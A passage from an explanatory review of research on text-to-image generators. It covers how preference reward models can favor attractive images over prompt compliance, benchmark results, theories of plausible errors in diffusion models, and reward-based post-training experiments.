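| Qwen3-2B | Preferences only | 66.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-2B | Preferences and same-image pairs | 66.3 | 85.3 |
| SmolVLM2 | None | 55.7 | 76.1 |
| SmolVLM2 | Preferences only | 58.4 | 69.4 |
| SmolVLM2 | Preferences and same-image pairs | 58.8 | 73.6 |

The added pairs restored nearly all of Qwen3-2B's average understanding score without reducing preference accuracy, but results varied by test. On CV-Count, the model rose to 71.7%, well above its original 60.4%. On CV-Relation, a test of spatial relations, it fell from 87.3% to 78.9% after preference training and to 74.5% with the added pairs.

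The gains also appear on MJ-Bench, where a caption shortcut can't help because both images in a pair were generated for the same prompt. Human labels record which image matches the prompt better. Accuracy rose from 62.4% with preferences only to 68.0% with the added pairs. The largest gain was in counting, from 66.1% to 75.0%. Accuracy on actions rose by 7 points, although none of the wrong captions had targeted actions.

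Both the format of the pairs and the information in them mattered. When Su and colleagues used the same datasets to train the model to answer questions alongside its preference training, understanding reached only 82.2% and preference accuracy only 65.2%.

One way to test whether a better reward model leads to better images is to generate many images for each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. GenEval then measures how often the chosen image has the right objects, colors, counts and positions. With 50 images per prompt, the generator SD-Turbo scored 64.5% using the new reward model and 62.4% using HPSv3, the next best. FLUX.1-Schnell scored 78.1% using the new model and 75.7% using the next best, untuned CLIP. With PickScore, FLUX.1-Schnell improved only from 70.1% with four images per prompt to 71.6% with 50. Su and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.0% over other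 reward models.

The same-image pairs made a much larger difference in post-training than in image selection. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each version of their reward model, using prompts that people had typed into a website. With the preferences-only version, the generator's GenEval score fell from about 46% at the tenth training step to about 39% at the fiftieth. With the added pairs, it rose to 61.5%. Another generator, SANA, did not improve with the preferences-only version but reached about 56% with the added pairs. The difference was probably larger in post-training because selection can only choose among images the generator already makes, while post-training keeps moving the generator toward whatever earns a high reward.

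The falling score is evidence of displacement, since compliance got worse during training. But the reward came from general preferences, not from looks alone, and the reported fall is measured from the tenth step rather than from before training. The score's rise with the other reward model also shows that the generator could do better.

The improvement seems to have done little harm to the images' appearance. An automatic aesthetic predictor gave Stable Diffusion's images an average score of 6.42 with either reward model. SANA's average was 6.50 with preferences only and 6.41 with the added pairs.

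### When the prompt asks for an unattractive image

Same-image tests hold aesthetic quality constant. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead used prompts that conflict with aesthetic quality. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to ask for qualities that people usually avoid, such as blur, clashing colors, poor lighting or negative emotion. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt.

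A reward model then scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt. One prompt asked for poor lighting, a background without detail and a noisy, low-quality look. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a picture that matched this description and 11.56 to the clean picture from the original caption.

To decide which picture was right, Guo and colleagues used a large vision-language model, whose judgments agreed strongly with people's (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). After they removed ties, the scorers chose the right picture this often:

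| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.3% |
| CLIP-L (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| BLIP-L (no preference training) | 96.5% |

Developers built several of the reward models from image-text matching models like CLIP-L and BLIP-L. CLIP-L and BLIP-L did better than every reward model in the table, so the prompts were not too complicated for models of this type. HPSv3, the best predictor of people's preferences in Su and colleagues' comparison, did worse than guessing.

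The high scores at the bottom of the table are less impressive than they look, because a program that always chose the unattractive picture would also have scored about 90%. Other statistics from Guo and colleagues imply that this picture was the right answer in roughly nine out of ten pairs or more. HPSv3's low score is harder to discount, because it means the model usually chose the more attractive picture when that picture was wrong.

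Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to make them look sad, angry or afraid, and tried to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 gave the higher score to the angry version only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. They also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or grain, and generated a clean version of each subject. HPSv3 rated the clean version 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt asked for the effect.

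Some generators trained for general appeal have the same bias. DanceFlux is the generator Flux Dev further trained on HPSv2.1 and a measure of prompt adherence. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its picture for the original caption did. Its scores for showing the requested emotion were 0.27 for anger and 0.61 for happiness, while Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for both. This again suggests displacement, since the training made happiness easier to get and anger harder. However, training on PickScore did not significantly reduce the success rate of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

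One objection is that a reward model that favors sharp, cheerful images will rarely do harm, because few people ask for anything else. Guo and colleagues answer a related objection, that it is practical for a default to please the majority. They accept general preferences as a default but argue that these shouldn't override an explicit request. They also point out that Nano Banana and GPT-Image can make both conventional and deliberately unattractive pictures.

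For the question of masking, how often such prompts occur matters less than how a reward model weighs looks against the prompt when scoring them. But the test is an extreme case, because the image's attractiveness is itself the error. Correcting a reversed arrow in a polished diagram would leave it just as polished, so a reward model could reward polish and still score the corrected version higher. HPSv3's 38.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would miss an ordinary logical error. The 62.4% on MJ-Bench from Su and colleagues' preferences-only model is probably closer to ordinary use, although that is a different reward model.

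### Scorers that misjudge diagrams

Reward models can be unreliable even about looks. Before Liao and colleagues chose an aesthetic scorer for AIBench, they compared several with people's ranking of the figures from five sources:

| Source of the figures | People's rank | PickScore | Aesthetic Score | Model judge | UniPercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1 | 19.72 | 5.210 | 8.87 | 57.5 |
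| Nano Banana Pro | 2 | 19.90 | 5.181 | 8.63 | 55.0 |
| Published papers | 3 | 19.42 | 5.193 | 8.92 | 51.1 |
| Wan 2.6 | 4 | 19.87 | 5.151 | 7.60 | 51.5 |
| FLUX2-dev | 5 | 20.13 | 5.150 | 5.53 | 42.4 |

PickScore gives its highest score to FLUX2-dev, which people ranked last, and its rank correlation with human rankings is −0.5. It was trained on the choices of people who typed their own prompts into a website, so technical diagrams are probably unlike most of its training data.

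Liao and colleagues chose UniPercept, which has a rank correlation of +0.9 with people's ranking. They rejected the Aesthetic Score, a small predictor on top of CLIP, because its values hardly vary, although its correlation is also +0.9. Five sources are enough to identify a scorer as bad as PickScore but too few to separate the better ones.

The Aesthetic Score's narrow range also matters for Su and colleagues' results, because they apparently used the same predictor or a closely related one. The best and worst diagrams here differ by only 0.06 points, so the 0.09-point drop in SANA's images could be visible to people, although a given difference may not mean the same for diagrams as for photographs.

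### General and specific questions

Model judges can explain their scores and answer questions, which most reward models cannot. How well these judges find errors depends heavily on what the researcher asks.

*AIBench* tested three ways of evaluating diagrams against a ranking by experts, who had compared the images in pairs without knowing their source. Liao and colleagues' method of asking many specific questions had a rank correlation of 0.886 with the experts' ranking. Having a model judge choose between two diagrams gave 0.714, and asking it for a direct score gave 0.600. The ranking covered only six sets of diagrams, so moving one or two of them would change these figures a lot. The result favors specific questions but doesn't isolate their effect, because the methods also used different models, Qwen3-VL to answer the questions and Gemini 3 Flash for the comparisons and direct scores.

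*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* tested judges on one attribute at a time. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images, and several models judged the same pairs. GPT-4o agreed with people more closely about whether the right objects were present (a correlation of 0.50) than about aesthetics (0.38). This result would be surprising if attractive images generally caused the judge to overlook missing content. In people's ratings, the presence of the right objects had the weakest link with overall preference. People may care little about this attribute, or both images in most pairs may have contained the right objects.

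The study also made simple tests with known answers. For anatomy, it used plain computer renderings of a human body, half of them with joints in impossible positions. For composition, a judge had to decide whether two objects were in the stated positions:

| Test | Human | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best specially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
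| Composition | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 91.2% |
| Style | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.8% |

On anatomy, the general models performed close to chance. They often labeled a normal pose, such as running or kicking a ball, as impossible. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles, but their verdicts did not improve. All of these renderings were equally plain, so beauty can't explain the mistakes. A judge that misses a deformed hand in a beautiful portrait may likewise be unable to recognize the deformity in any picture, in which case the portrait's beauty is not masking it.

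The models in that study date from 2024. In October 2026, Fu and colleagues published TerraVis, which uses the newer GPT-5.5 to look for violations of real-world constraints, such as objects that pass through each other or reflections that don't match. Three people rated each of several thousand images from five generators, and their ratings served as the standard for comparing scorers.

Existing scorers' ratings correlated weakly with people's. On the GenAI-Bench prompts, the rank correlation was 0.02 for an aesthetic predictor, 0.10 for HPSv3 and 0.12 for VQAScore, a measure of prompt adherence. On the other prompt set, COCO-T2I, HPSv3 reached 0.28 across all generators but only 0.03 for images from GPT Image 1.5 alone. It may have been detecting differences between weaker and stronger generators more than flaws in individual images. RAHF, which also rates plausibility, performed best among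 existing scorers, with 0.37 on GenAI-Bench and 0.29 on COCO-T2I.

Newer models do not solve the problem by themselves. GPT-5.5 gave almost every image a high score when asked only to rate its consistency with the real world from 1 to 5. When Fu and colleagues put the full list of possible violations into one prompt, GPT-5.5 found 15% of the flawed images on COCO-T2I and 20% on GenAI-Bench. TerraVis, which asks a separate question about each of 18 kinds of violation, found 52% and 48%.

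Some of this gain comes from flagging more images. On COCO-T2I, the share of flagged images that people also considered flawed fell from 86% to 76%. But the rank correlation with people's ratings also rose, from 0.28 to 0.44, which would not happen if the extra flags were random. Since the images were the same in both tests, GPT-5.5 could detect many errors that it missed when it had to form one overall judgment. The images' attractiveness may have influenced that judgment, or the model may not have checked for each possible error. Fu and colleagues did not vary how attractive the images were, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

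The human ratings are imperfect too. In one picture, an open book contained tiny, meaningless marks instead of text, but two of the three raters gave it the full score. TerraVis also excludes charts and diagrams, so it offers no evidence about reversed arrows.

Detailed questions take time, which matters when a developer scores very many images during post-training. On one graphics processor, TerraVis takes 1.17 seconds per image with an open model as the judge, about 18 times as long as HPSv3.

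## Theory of why generated images can look right and be wrong

A generator learns to make images before any reward model scores them, so errors that already exist at that stage can't come from preference training. Several theories predict that noise-removal training alone is enough to produce such errors.

### How little a wrong digit adds to the training loss

The noise-removal loss is a squared error averaged over the whole image, so an error in a small area adds little to it. For example, if a 1024 by 1024 pixel chart has one wrong digit that fits in a 40 by 40 square, the square covers 1,600 of 1,048,576 pixels, or about 0.15%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every pixel in the square is off by 0.5, the average squared error is 0.0015 × 0.25, or about 0.0004. Making every pixel in the chart 0.02 too bright gives the same average, because 0.02² is also 0.0004, but few people would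 notice that change, whereas the wrong digit makes the chart false.

The pixel share can't by itself explain why appearance turns out better than content. A network can still learn to avoid an error that carries a small penalty, since training can run for hundreds of thousands of steps. Many details that make an image look good, such as the crisp edges of letters, also take up few pixels. It may matter more that a network can usually work out a crisp edge from the pixels around it, while the right digit may depend on the height of a bar on the other side of the chart.

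The 0.15% is also only a rough guide to current generators. Most compute the loss on a compressed representation, in which errors don't correspond one-to-one to errors in pixels. Developers also weight some noise levels more than others. Under heavy noise nobody could tell which digit the image contains, and under very light noise it is obvious, so the choice of digit matters mainly at the levels in between. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) reports a similar result for tiny black-and-white images, where learning a rule was tied to an intermediate noise level. A wrong digit could therefore count for more or less than its area suggests, depending on how much weight training gives to such levels.

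### Mosaics of plausible patches

A network that minimized the loss perfectly would make no new errors, because it would make no new images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from this puzzle. With the mixture xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, the best prediction of the clean image is a weighted average of all the training images φ:

prediction = Σ W(φ)φ, with W(φ) proportional to exp(−‖xₜ − (1 − t)φ‖² / 2t²)

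The training images closest to the noisy image get the most weight. As the noise falls, nearly all the weight moves to a single training image, and the generator copies it.

To explain why real networks don't do this, Kamb and Ganguli make two assumptions about convolutional networks. The prediction for a pixel depends only on a small window around it (locality), and the calculation is the same everywhere in the image (equivariance), except that a window at the edge can reveal its position. They derive the best prediction under these limits. For each pixel, it compares the noisy window with every window of the same size in the training images, then averages the central pixels of those windows, using weights of the same form as above. Distant parts of the new image can therefore come from different training images, and the result is a mosaic of patches that fit their neighbors.

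In the simplest example, the training set has one black image and one white image, and the window is 3 by 3 pixels. The theory allows any image in which each pixel has the majority color of its window. A half-black, half-white image meets this condition, although the training set contained nothing like it.

The same mechanism explains why networks that Kamb and Ganguli trained on small pictures of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. Late in the process, each part of the picture depends only on a window less than about 5 pixels wide around it, so it can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. Each leg looks normal, but the total is wrong. The theory produced the same errors as the networks when both started from the same noise.

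Kamb and Ganguli compared the theory's images with those of trained networks on four datasets of small images. The median r², where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the dataset and network. However, they had to set the window size at each stage from measurements of the trained networks. For one network trained on faces, a version of the theory that accounts for each pixel's position worked better, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every picture.

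The theory predicts images less accurately for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets each part of an image use information from all the others. On one dataset, the theory's median r² was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a model that only copies training images. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic into a coherent object. Since many current generators use attention, the theory probably explains only some of their errors.

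Later work suggests that local behavior doesn't depend on a convolutional design. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that it comes from the statistics of the images. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) finds that networks able to use the whole image still tend to draw each symbol independently, which can produce well-formed letters in a meaningless order. The paper attributes this to how noise-removal training proceeds when any two symbols are nearly independent, and finds that the bias appears early and persists through long training.

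Too little data can have a similar effect. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a model trained on artificial data with five levels of rules. The model had 1,024 training examples but needed about 10,000 to learn every level. It learned only the lower levels, so its output was coherent locally but not as a whole.

Some explanations for wrong counts and malformed anatomy don't depend on an aesthetic reward. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines counts that never occur in the training data, such as six fingers in a dataset of real hands, so the generator can't have copied the error. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) traces malformed hands and misaligned eyes to unstable regions in the set of images that a model has learned to produce, where the model allows kinds of variation that real images don't have.

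### Coarse rules and exact rules

Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, tested whether generators learn relationships that hold throughout their training images. They made four sets of simple pictures, each with a coarse rule and an exact one, and trained a separate generator on each set:

| Picture | Coarse rule | Exact rule | R² |
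|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow are on opposite sides of the pole | Sun, top of pole and end of shadow lie on a line | 0.85 |
| Two rectangles | The nearer one is longer | Lengths follow a fixed proportion to distance | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | Their sizes differ | One radius is √2 times the other | 0.57 |
| Two squares | The lower one is larger | Its sides are 1.5 times as long | 0.79 |

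R² measures how closely the generated pictures fit a straight-line relationship between the two quantities in the exact rule. The training pictures score close to 1.

The generators almost never broke a coarse rule. Han and colleagues excluded the 25% to 42% of pictures in which a required object was missing or unrecognizable, and found only one violation in the rest. The generators did much worse on the exact rules, and only ten of the generated shadow pictures came within 1% of the correct proportions. That standard is strict for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, where a one-pixel error in a pole 6 to 13 pixels tall changes its height by 8% to 16%. The R² values are a fairer measure, and they also differ clearly from those of the training pictures.

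More training helped only at first. On the shadow task, R² rose from 0.19 after 200 passes through the data to 0.85 after 400, but was still about 0.85 after 4,000. Ten times as many pictures, networks with up to nine times as many parameters, and a resolution of 64 by 64 made little difference. Han and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell exact pictures from nearly exact ones and used it to steer the generator. This raised R² by at most 0.10, probably because the classifier was right only 60% to 80% of the time.

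FID, a common measure of realism, can miss this kind of failure because it compares only the average and covariance of features in real and generated images. Han and colleagues give an example in which the real data form two round clusters, centered on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the generated data form a single elongated cloud. The averages and covariances are identical, so FID is 0, the best possible score, even though the relationship between the two features is wrong in the generated data.

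### What the hidden-rule proof assumes

Han and colleagues also prove that one type of network can't learn an exact rule. In their model, an image has two patches with patterns u and v, whose strengths must add up to 1:

x⁽¹⁾ = ζu, x⁽²⁾ = (1 − ζ)v

A correct denoiser keeps the sum of the estimated strengths at 1 for every noisy image. The proof concerns a two-layer network that processes each patch separately. Han and colleagues define its error as the average squared deviation from the correct sum, up to a scaling factor, which splits into two parts:

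error = bias² + variance

In the simplest version of the network, they show that both parts stay above a positive constant after training.

For example, suppose noise makes the strengths look like 0.7 and 0.5. A network that receives both patches could correct them to 0.6 and 0.4. A network that processes each patch separately cannot detect that the sum is too high.

Han and colleagues conclude that the noise-removal objective is incompatible with learning exact rules, but their proof doesn't show this. The correct denoiser in their model both minimizes the objective and obeys the rule. The network in the proof fails because it can't compare the patches. Their experiments are better evidence about real generators, because they include networks with attention, which can compare distant parts of a picture and still miss the exact rules.

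### Valid pixels first, rules later

Wang and colleagues measured how long it takes to learn rules of different complexity. Their images have 36 pixels, each black or white, divided into groups of G pixels. Each group must contain an even number of black pixels. This rule is hard to learn from parts of a group because any G − 1 of its pixels can have any combination of colors.

The networks first learned to produce pixels that were clearly black or white. At this stage, their images resembled the training images but obeyed the rule only by chance, which happens in one image out of 4,096 for groups of three. They learned the rule later, after about 1,000 training steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. No network learned it for groups of nine or more within a million steps.

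With enough training, the networks also began to copy training images. How long this took depended mostly on the number of images and hardly at all on the rule. For 4,096 images, a formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to their results gives about 460,000 steps. If a network needs longer than that to learn a rule, it starts copying first. More images can help by delaying the copying. A network learned the rule for groups of six from about 4,000 images, but not from 2,000.

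A rule that involves the whole image can still be easy to learn. The networks learned to make a fixed number of the 36 pixels white about as quickly as they learned the rule for groups of two. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the rule, since each pixel contributes separately to a count, whereas an even-number rule depends on the product of all the pixel values in a group. Few real images follow rules like these, so the learning times are little evidence of how long a generator needs to learn the direction of arrows.

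The same order of events appeared in networks that predict an image piece by piece, although they learned both the rules and the training images faster. Slow rule learning is therefore not limited to networks that remove noise.

Image generators' failure to follow rules is not always permanent. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) shows that generators can learn from images to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They learn it through "grokking," in which they first fit the training examples and only later become able to solve new ones.

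A generator can also break a rule that it has largely learned. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) points out that the network is trained only on noisy versions of correct examples. An early mistake during generation may therefore produce a state unlike any in its training, and the standard procedure can preserve that mistake through the later steps. For instance, a wrong digit in a number puzzle could remain and become sharper as the noise disappears. The paper proposes making each step depend less on the current state and training the network on its own predictions.

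### The trade-off in image restoration

A different line of theory proves that realism can conflict with accuracy, but it concerns the restoration of damaged images. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, consider an original image X, a damaged version Y and a restored version X̂. Distortion is the average difference between X̂ and X. Perceptual quality is how closely the restored images as a group resemble natural images as a group, whether or not each one matches its original. They define the best achievable perceptual quality at each level of distortion as

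P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here Δ measures the difference between two images, and d measures the difference between two distributions, so a lower P means greater realism. Blau and Michaeli prove that, for any measure of distortion, P(D) never increases as the allowed distortion D grows. Once a method is on this curve, it can usually become more realistic only by becoming less accurate.

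Suppose, for example, that an image is missing one pixel, which was black (−1) or white (+1) with equal probability, and nothing in the rest of the image indicates which. Filling it with gray (0) minimizes the average squared error, to 1, but no original had a gray pixel there. Choosing black or white at random looks perfectly natural, but the average squared error is 2, because the error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half.

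This doubling is the worst case. Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a later formula for the whole curve, with realism measured by the Wasserstein-2 distance:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the minimum error, and P* is the distance from natural images at that error. Both are 1 for the missing pixel. Removing half of the distance raises the error from 1 to 1.25, and removing the rest raises it to 2, so the last gains in realism add the most error.

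Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a similar result for uncertainty, which they measure by how widely the errors of a restoration are spread. Their measure, entropy power, is based on the entropy h, and for an image with d values the uncertainty inherent in the problem is

N(X|Y) = e^(2h(X|Y)/d) / (2πe)

They show that a perfectly realistic restoration has at least twice this uncertainty. Intuitively, such a restoration is like a second, independent draw from the possible originals, and the difference between two independent draws varies more than either draw does.

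Cohen and colleagues treat higher uncertainty as more hallucination, meaning realistic details that the original didn't have. In their tests of methods for enlarging images and filling in missing areas, no method combined high perceptual quality with low uncertainty. But the measure doesn't distinguish trivial errors, such as an invented blade of grass, from important ones, such as an invented tumor. They also used an upper bound on uncertainty in the main tests, because entropy is difficult to estimate for whole images.

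Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, come closer to measuring errors of content. In addition to distortion and perceptual difference, they consider the error rate of a classifier that identifies what the restored image shows. They prove that the three can't all be minimized at once.

Realistic errors are also hard to find. *HalluGen* (2025) notes that labeling them in restored images requires experts, who often disagree. This is a reason to expect that realism masks errors in restored images, though the difficulty may instead come from not having the original to compare with.

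### Why the theorems don't carry over to prompts

Generating an image from a prompt differs from restoring one because there is usually no single original to recover. Thousands of very different images could satisfy "a red mug on a table." If distortion is the distance to one photograph of a mug, a correct image of a different mug has high distortion but no errors.

Prompt adherence and rule compliance depend on whether an image belongs to the set of correct images. Suppose every real image that matches a prompt is correct. A generator that perfectly reproduced the distribution of those images would then be perfectly realistic and never break a rule, so realism and compliance would not conflict.

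A generator that ignored its prompts and returned random photographs would have perfect perceptual quality by Blau and Michaeli's definition, but very poor adherence. Realism and adherence can differ in this way without a trade-off between them, because another generator could be just as realistic and also follow the prompt.

The theorems apply more closely when only one answer is right and the generator can't determine it. Suppose a prompt describes a method, and the generator has no information about whether the arrow should point left or right. If it has to draw a crisp arrow, it will be wrong half the time. A vague line without an arrowhead would avoid the error but look unfinished, so a generator that must produce a finished picture will draw an arrow that looks plausible even when it is wrong.

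Restoration differs from generation because the damage has destroyed information that no method can recover. A prompt often contains enough information to determine the arrow's direction, and a better generator could use it to remove the conflict without any loss of realism. Editing and restyling are closer to restoration because the result has to preserve a particular image, but the generator still receives the original intact.

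### Plausible errors without an aesthetic reward

Han et al. and Wang et al. trained generators without a reward model and only on images that obeyed the rules. Many of the generated images still looked like the training data but broke a rule. Kamb and Ganguli's networks, trained under the same conditions, drew three-legged trousers. Plausible errors in a finished generator are therefore not enough to show that preference training caused them.

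This is evidence against preference training as the only cause, but it doesn't rule it out as one cause. These networks are tiny compared with commercial generators, and nobody has shown what share of a commercial generator's errors comes from any of these mechanisms. Preference training could also make existing errors more common, as the falling GenEval score in Su and colleagues' experiment suggests.

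An and colleagues' claim that developers optimized for visual plausibility may also be true in a broader sense. Training a model to remove noise rewards resemblance to the training images, and local resemblance is easier to learn than a rule that connects distant parts of an image.

A change to the network might reduce such errors. *Think Before You Paint* (2026) reports that generators that easily satisfy rules over symbols struggle with the same rules in pixels. The paper adds a small network that reasons repeatedly within each noise-removal step and leaves the original generator unchanged. Trained only with a reconstruction loss, which compares the output with correct examples, the added network improved results on four families of rule-governed images, most of all on the hardest cases.

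## Training experiments that reward appearance, compliance or both

Noise-removal training alone can produce plausible errors, but rewarding appearance could make them more common. Researchers can test this by training copies of one generator on different rewards and comparing each copy with the original.

### Where appearance enters training

Developers can favor good-looking images when filtering the training data, fine-tuning a generator on selected images, or applying a reward.

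LAION, a nonprofit that publishes large collections of captioned web images, scored its images with an aesthetic predictor and sorted them into tiers by minimum score. Ban and colleagues point out that the predictor doesn't explicitly measure prompt adherence. A filter based on it could therefore keep an attractive photograph with a wrong caption and discard a plain but accurate diagram. A generator that saw few diagrams in training would have little chance to learn what arrows mean.

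Researchers also use the tiers to judge how large a difference is. Su and colleagues, for example, note that the aesthetic differences in their same-image experiment were smaller than the gap between neighboring tiers.

Training with selected images and rewards usually comes after a long first stage. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* that this first stage aims for as much knowledge of the world as possible, with little concern for image quality.

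The experiments below mostly vary the reward and do not change the original training images. To test a data filter, researchers would have to train the same generator from scratch twice, once on filtered images and once on unfiltered ones, which takes far more computation than a few thousand steps of post-training.

One experiment comes closer to testing the effect of training on selected images. As a comparison for their own method, Ban and colleagues had a generator make eight images for each prompt, then trained it on the highest-scoring image from each set. They did this three times. But they selected images for both general preference and prompt adherence, so the experiment can't show what happens when developers select for looks alone.

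### One generator, four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained four copies of Janus-Pro-1B, a small generator that predicts an image piece by piece. One copy received a preference reward, HPS. Another received a reward from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; a third, from ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth received a mix of HPS and the detector reward. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps.

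The copy trained on HPS scored higher on HPS and on a separate aesthetic measure, but lower on the detector and ORM measures. Its images had vivid, oversaturated colors. Hong and colleagues show only the first 1,200 steps of this run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

The copies trained on the detector or ORM reward improved on that reward but got worse on HPS, aesthetics and DeQA, a measure of image quality. They tended to draw simple scenes centered on the requested objects. Training on the mixed reward gave steadier and more moderate gains.

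So rewards for appearance are not the only ones that can lower other scores. McAllister and colleagues suggest that this happens because a reward corrects only what it measures, so everything else can drift. In noise-removal training, the training images determine a single best solution, so training keeps correcting every aspect of the output. They add that in common methods of training with a reward, most of each update is random noise that doesn't affect the reward but pushes the generator in arbitrary directions. Some of the damage may therefore come from the training method rather than the choice of reward.

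### A gain in consistency from a preference reward

Hong and colleagues also tested the trained generators on WISE, the benchmark of knowledge that a prompt only hints at. They repeated the experiment with Janus-Pro-7B, a larger version:

| Generator | Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B | Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
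| 1B | ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 |
| 1B | HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| 7B | None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B | Detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| 7B | ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| 7B | HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

The smaller generator's results suggest that rewarding looks does not always damage compliance. Preference training raised its consistency from 0.242 to 0.296, although it lowered its detector and ORM scores. Aesthetics rose about four times as much as consistency, so the gap between looks and compliance still widened.

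The rise in consistency may have little to do with the preference reward itself, because the detector reward produced almost the same gain. Part of the rise may also be due to masking, since GPT-4o gave all three scores and may have given more attractive pictures too much credit for consistency.

On the larger generator, preference training lowered consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. WISE has 1,000 prompts worth up to 2 points each, so the drop is 36 points out of 2,000, too small to mean much in a single training run. Realism fell by four times as much.

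The result is clearer on a second benchmark, LMM4LMM. Training the 1B generator on HPS raised its perceptual quality score from 0.406 to 0.424 but barely changed its score for how well images match their prompts, which went from 0.506 to 0.507. The detector reward raised the match score to 0.537, so the generator could improve on this measure. This pattern is consistent with HPS training neglecting prompt matching.

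HPS training lowered the 7B generator's match score from 0.542 to 0.521, which looks more like displacement than neglect. The same reward may therefore lead to neglect in a weak generator and displacement in a stronger one, perhaps because the weak one has less ability to lose.

### Deformed objects that the rewards miss

Whatever the reward, the trained generators often drew deformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one deformed image for the same prompt. They then checked which image each scorer preferred, counting a tie as half correct:

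| Scorer | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did about as well as chance. The Aesthetic Score gave the deformed image the higher score in 58% of pairs, and random scoring would produce a result this far from 50% only about 2% of the time. The deformed images may have had attractive features, such as stronger colors, that outweighed the deformity.

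The detector and ORM instead gave most pairs identical scores, probably because a bent tennis racket is still recognizable as a tennis racket. When their scores differed, they were right about three times out of four.

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. It asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic flaws, and uses the probabilities of the two possible answers:

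score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

A program repeatedly rewrote the question, using examples the model had got wrong, and kept the versions that worked best. ArtifactReward had an advantage in the test because Hong and colleagues had tuned its question on about 200 labeled images of the same kind.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training raised the 1B generator's realism on WISE from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered its aesthetics from 0.612 to 0.547. Consistency hardly changed and was 0.300 with both rewards. Part of the aesthetic gain from HPS alone therefore seems to have come from an exaggerated look that made the images less realistic. This test is of limited use for studying logic, because most of the deformities are as much faults of rendering as of content.

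### Rewarding compliance while limiting drift

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, show that a generator can become much better at following prompts with little loss of image quality. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with rewards that a program can calculate. If a prompt asks for a certain number of objects, for example, the reward is

r = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

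A picture with three giraffes instead of four gets a reward of 0.75. For text in images, the reward depends on how many letters must change to correct the text.

To stop the generator from drifting, Flow-GRPO subtracts a penalty from the reward:

objective = R − βD

D measures how far the trained generator has moved from the original. At each step it is proportional to the squared difference between the two networks' predictions, ‖v − v_original‖². The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A generator can still change a lot under this objective, but only where the change increases the reward enough to outweigh the penalty.

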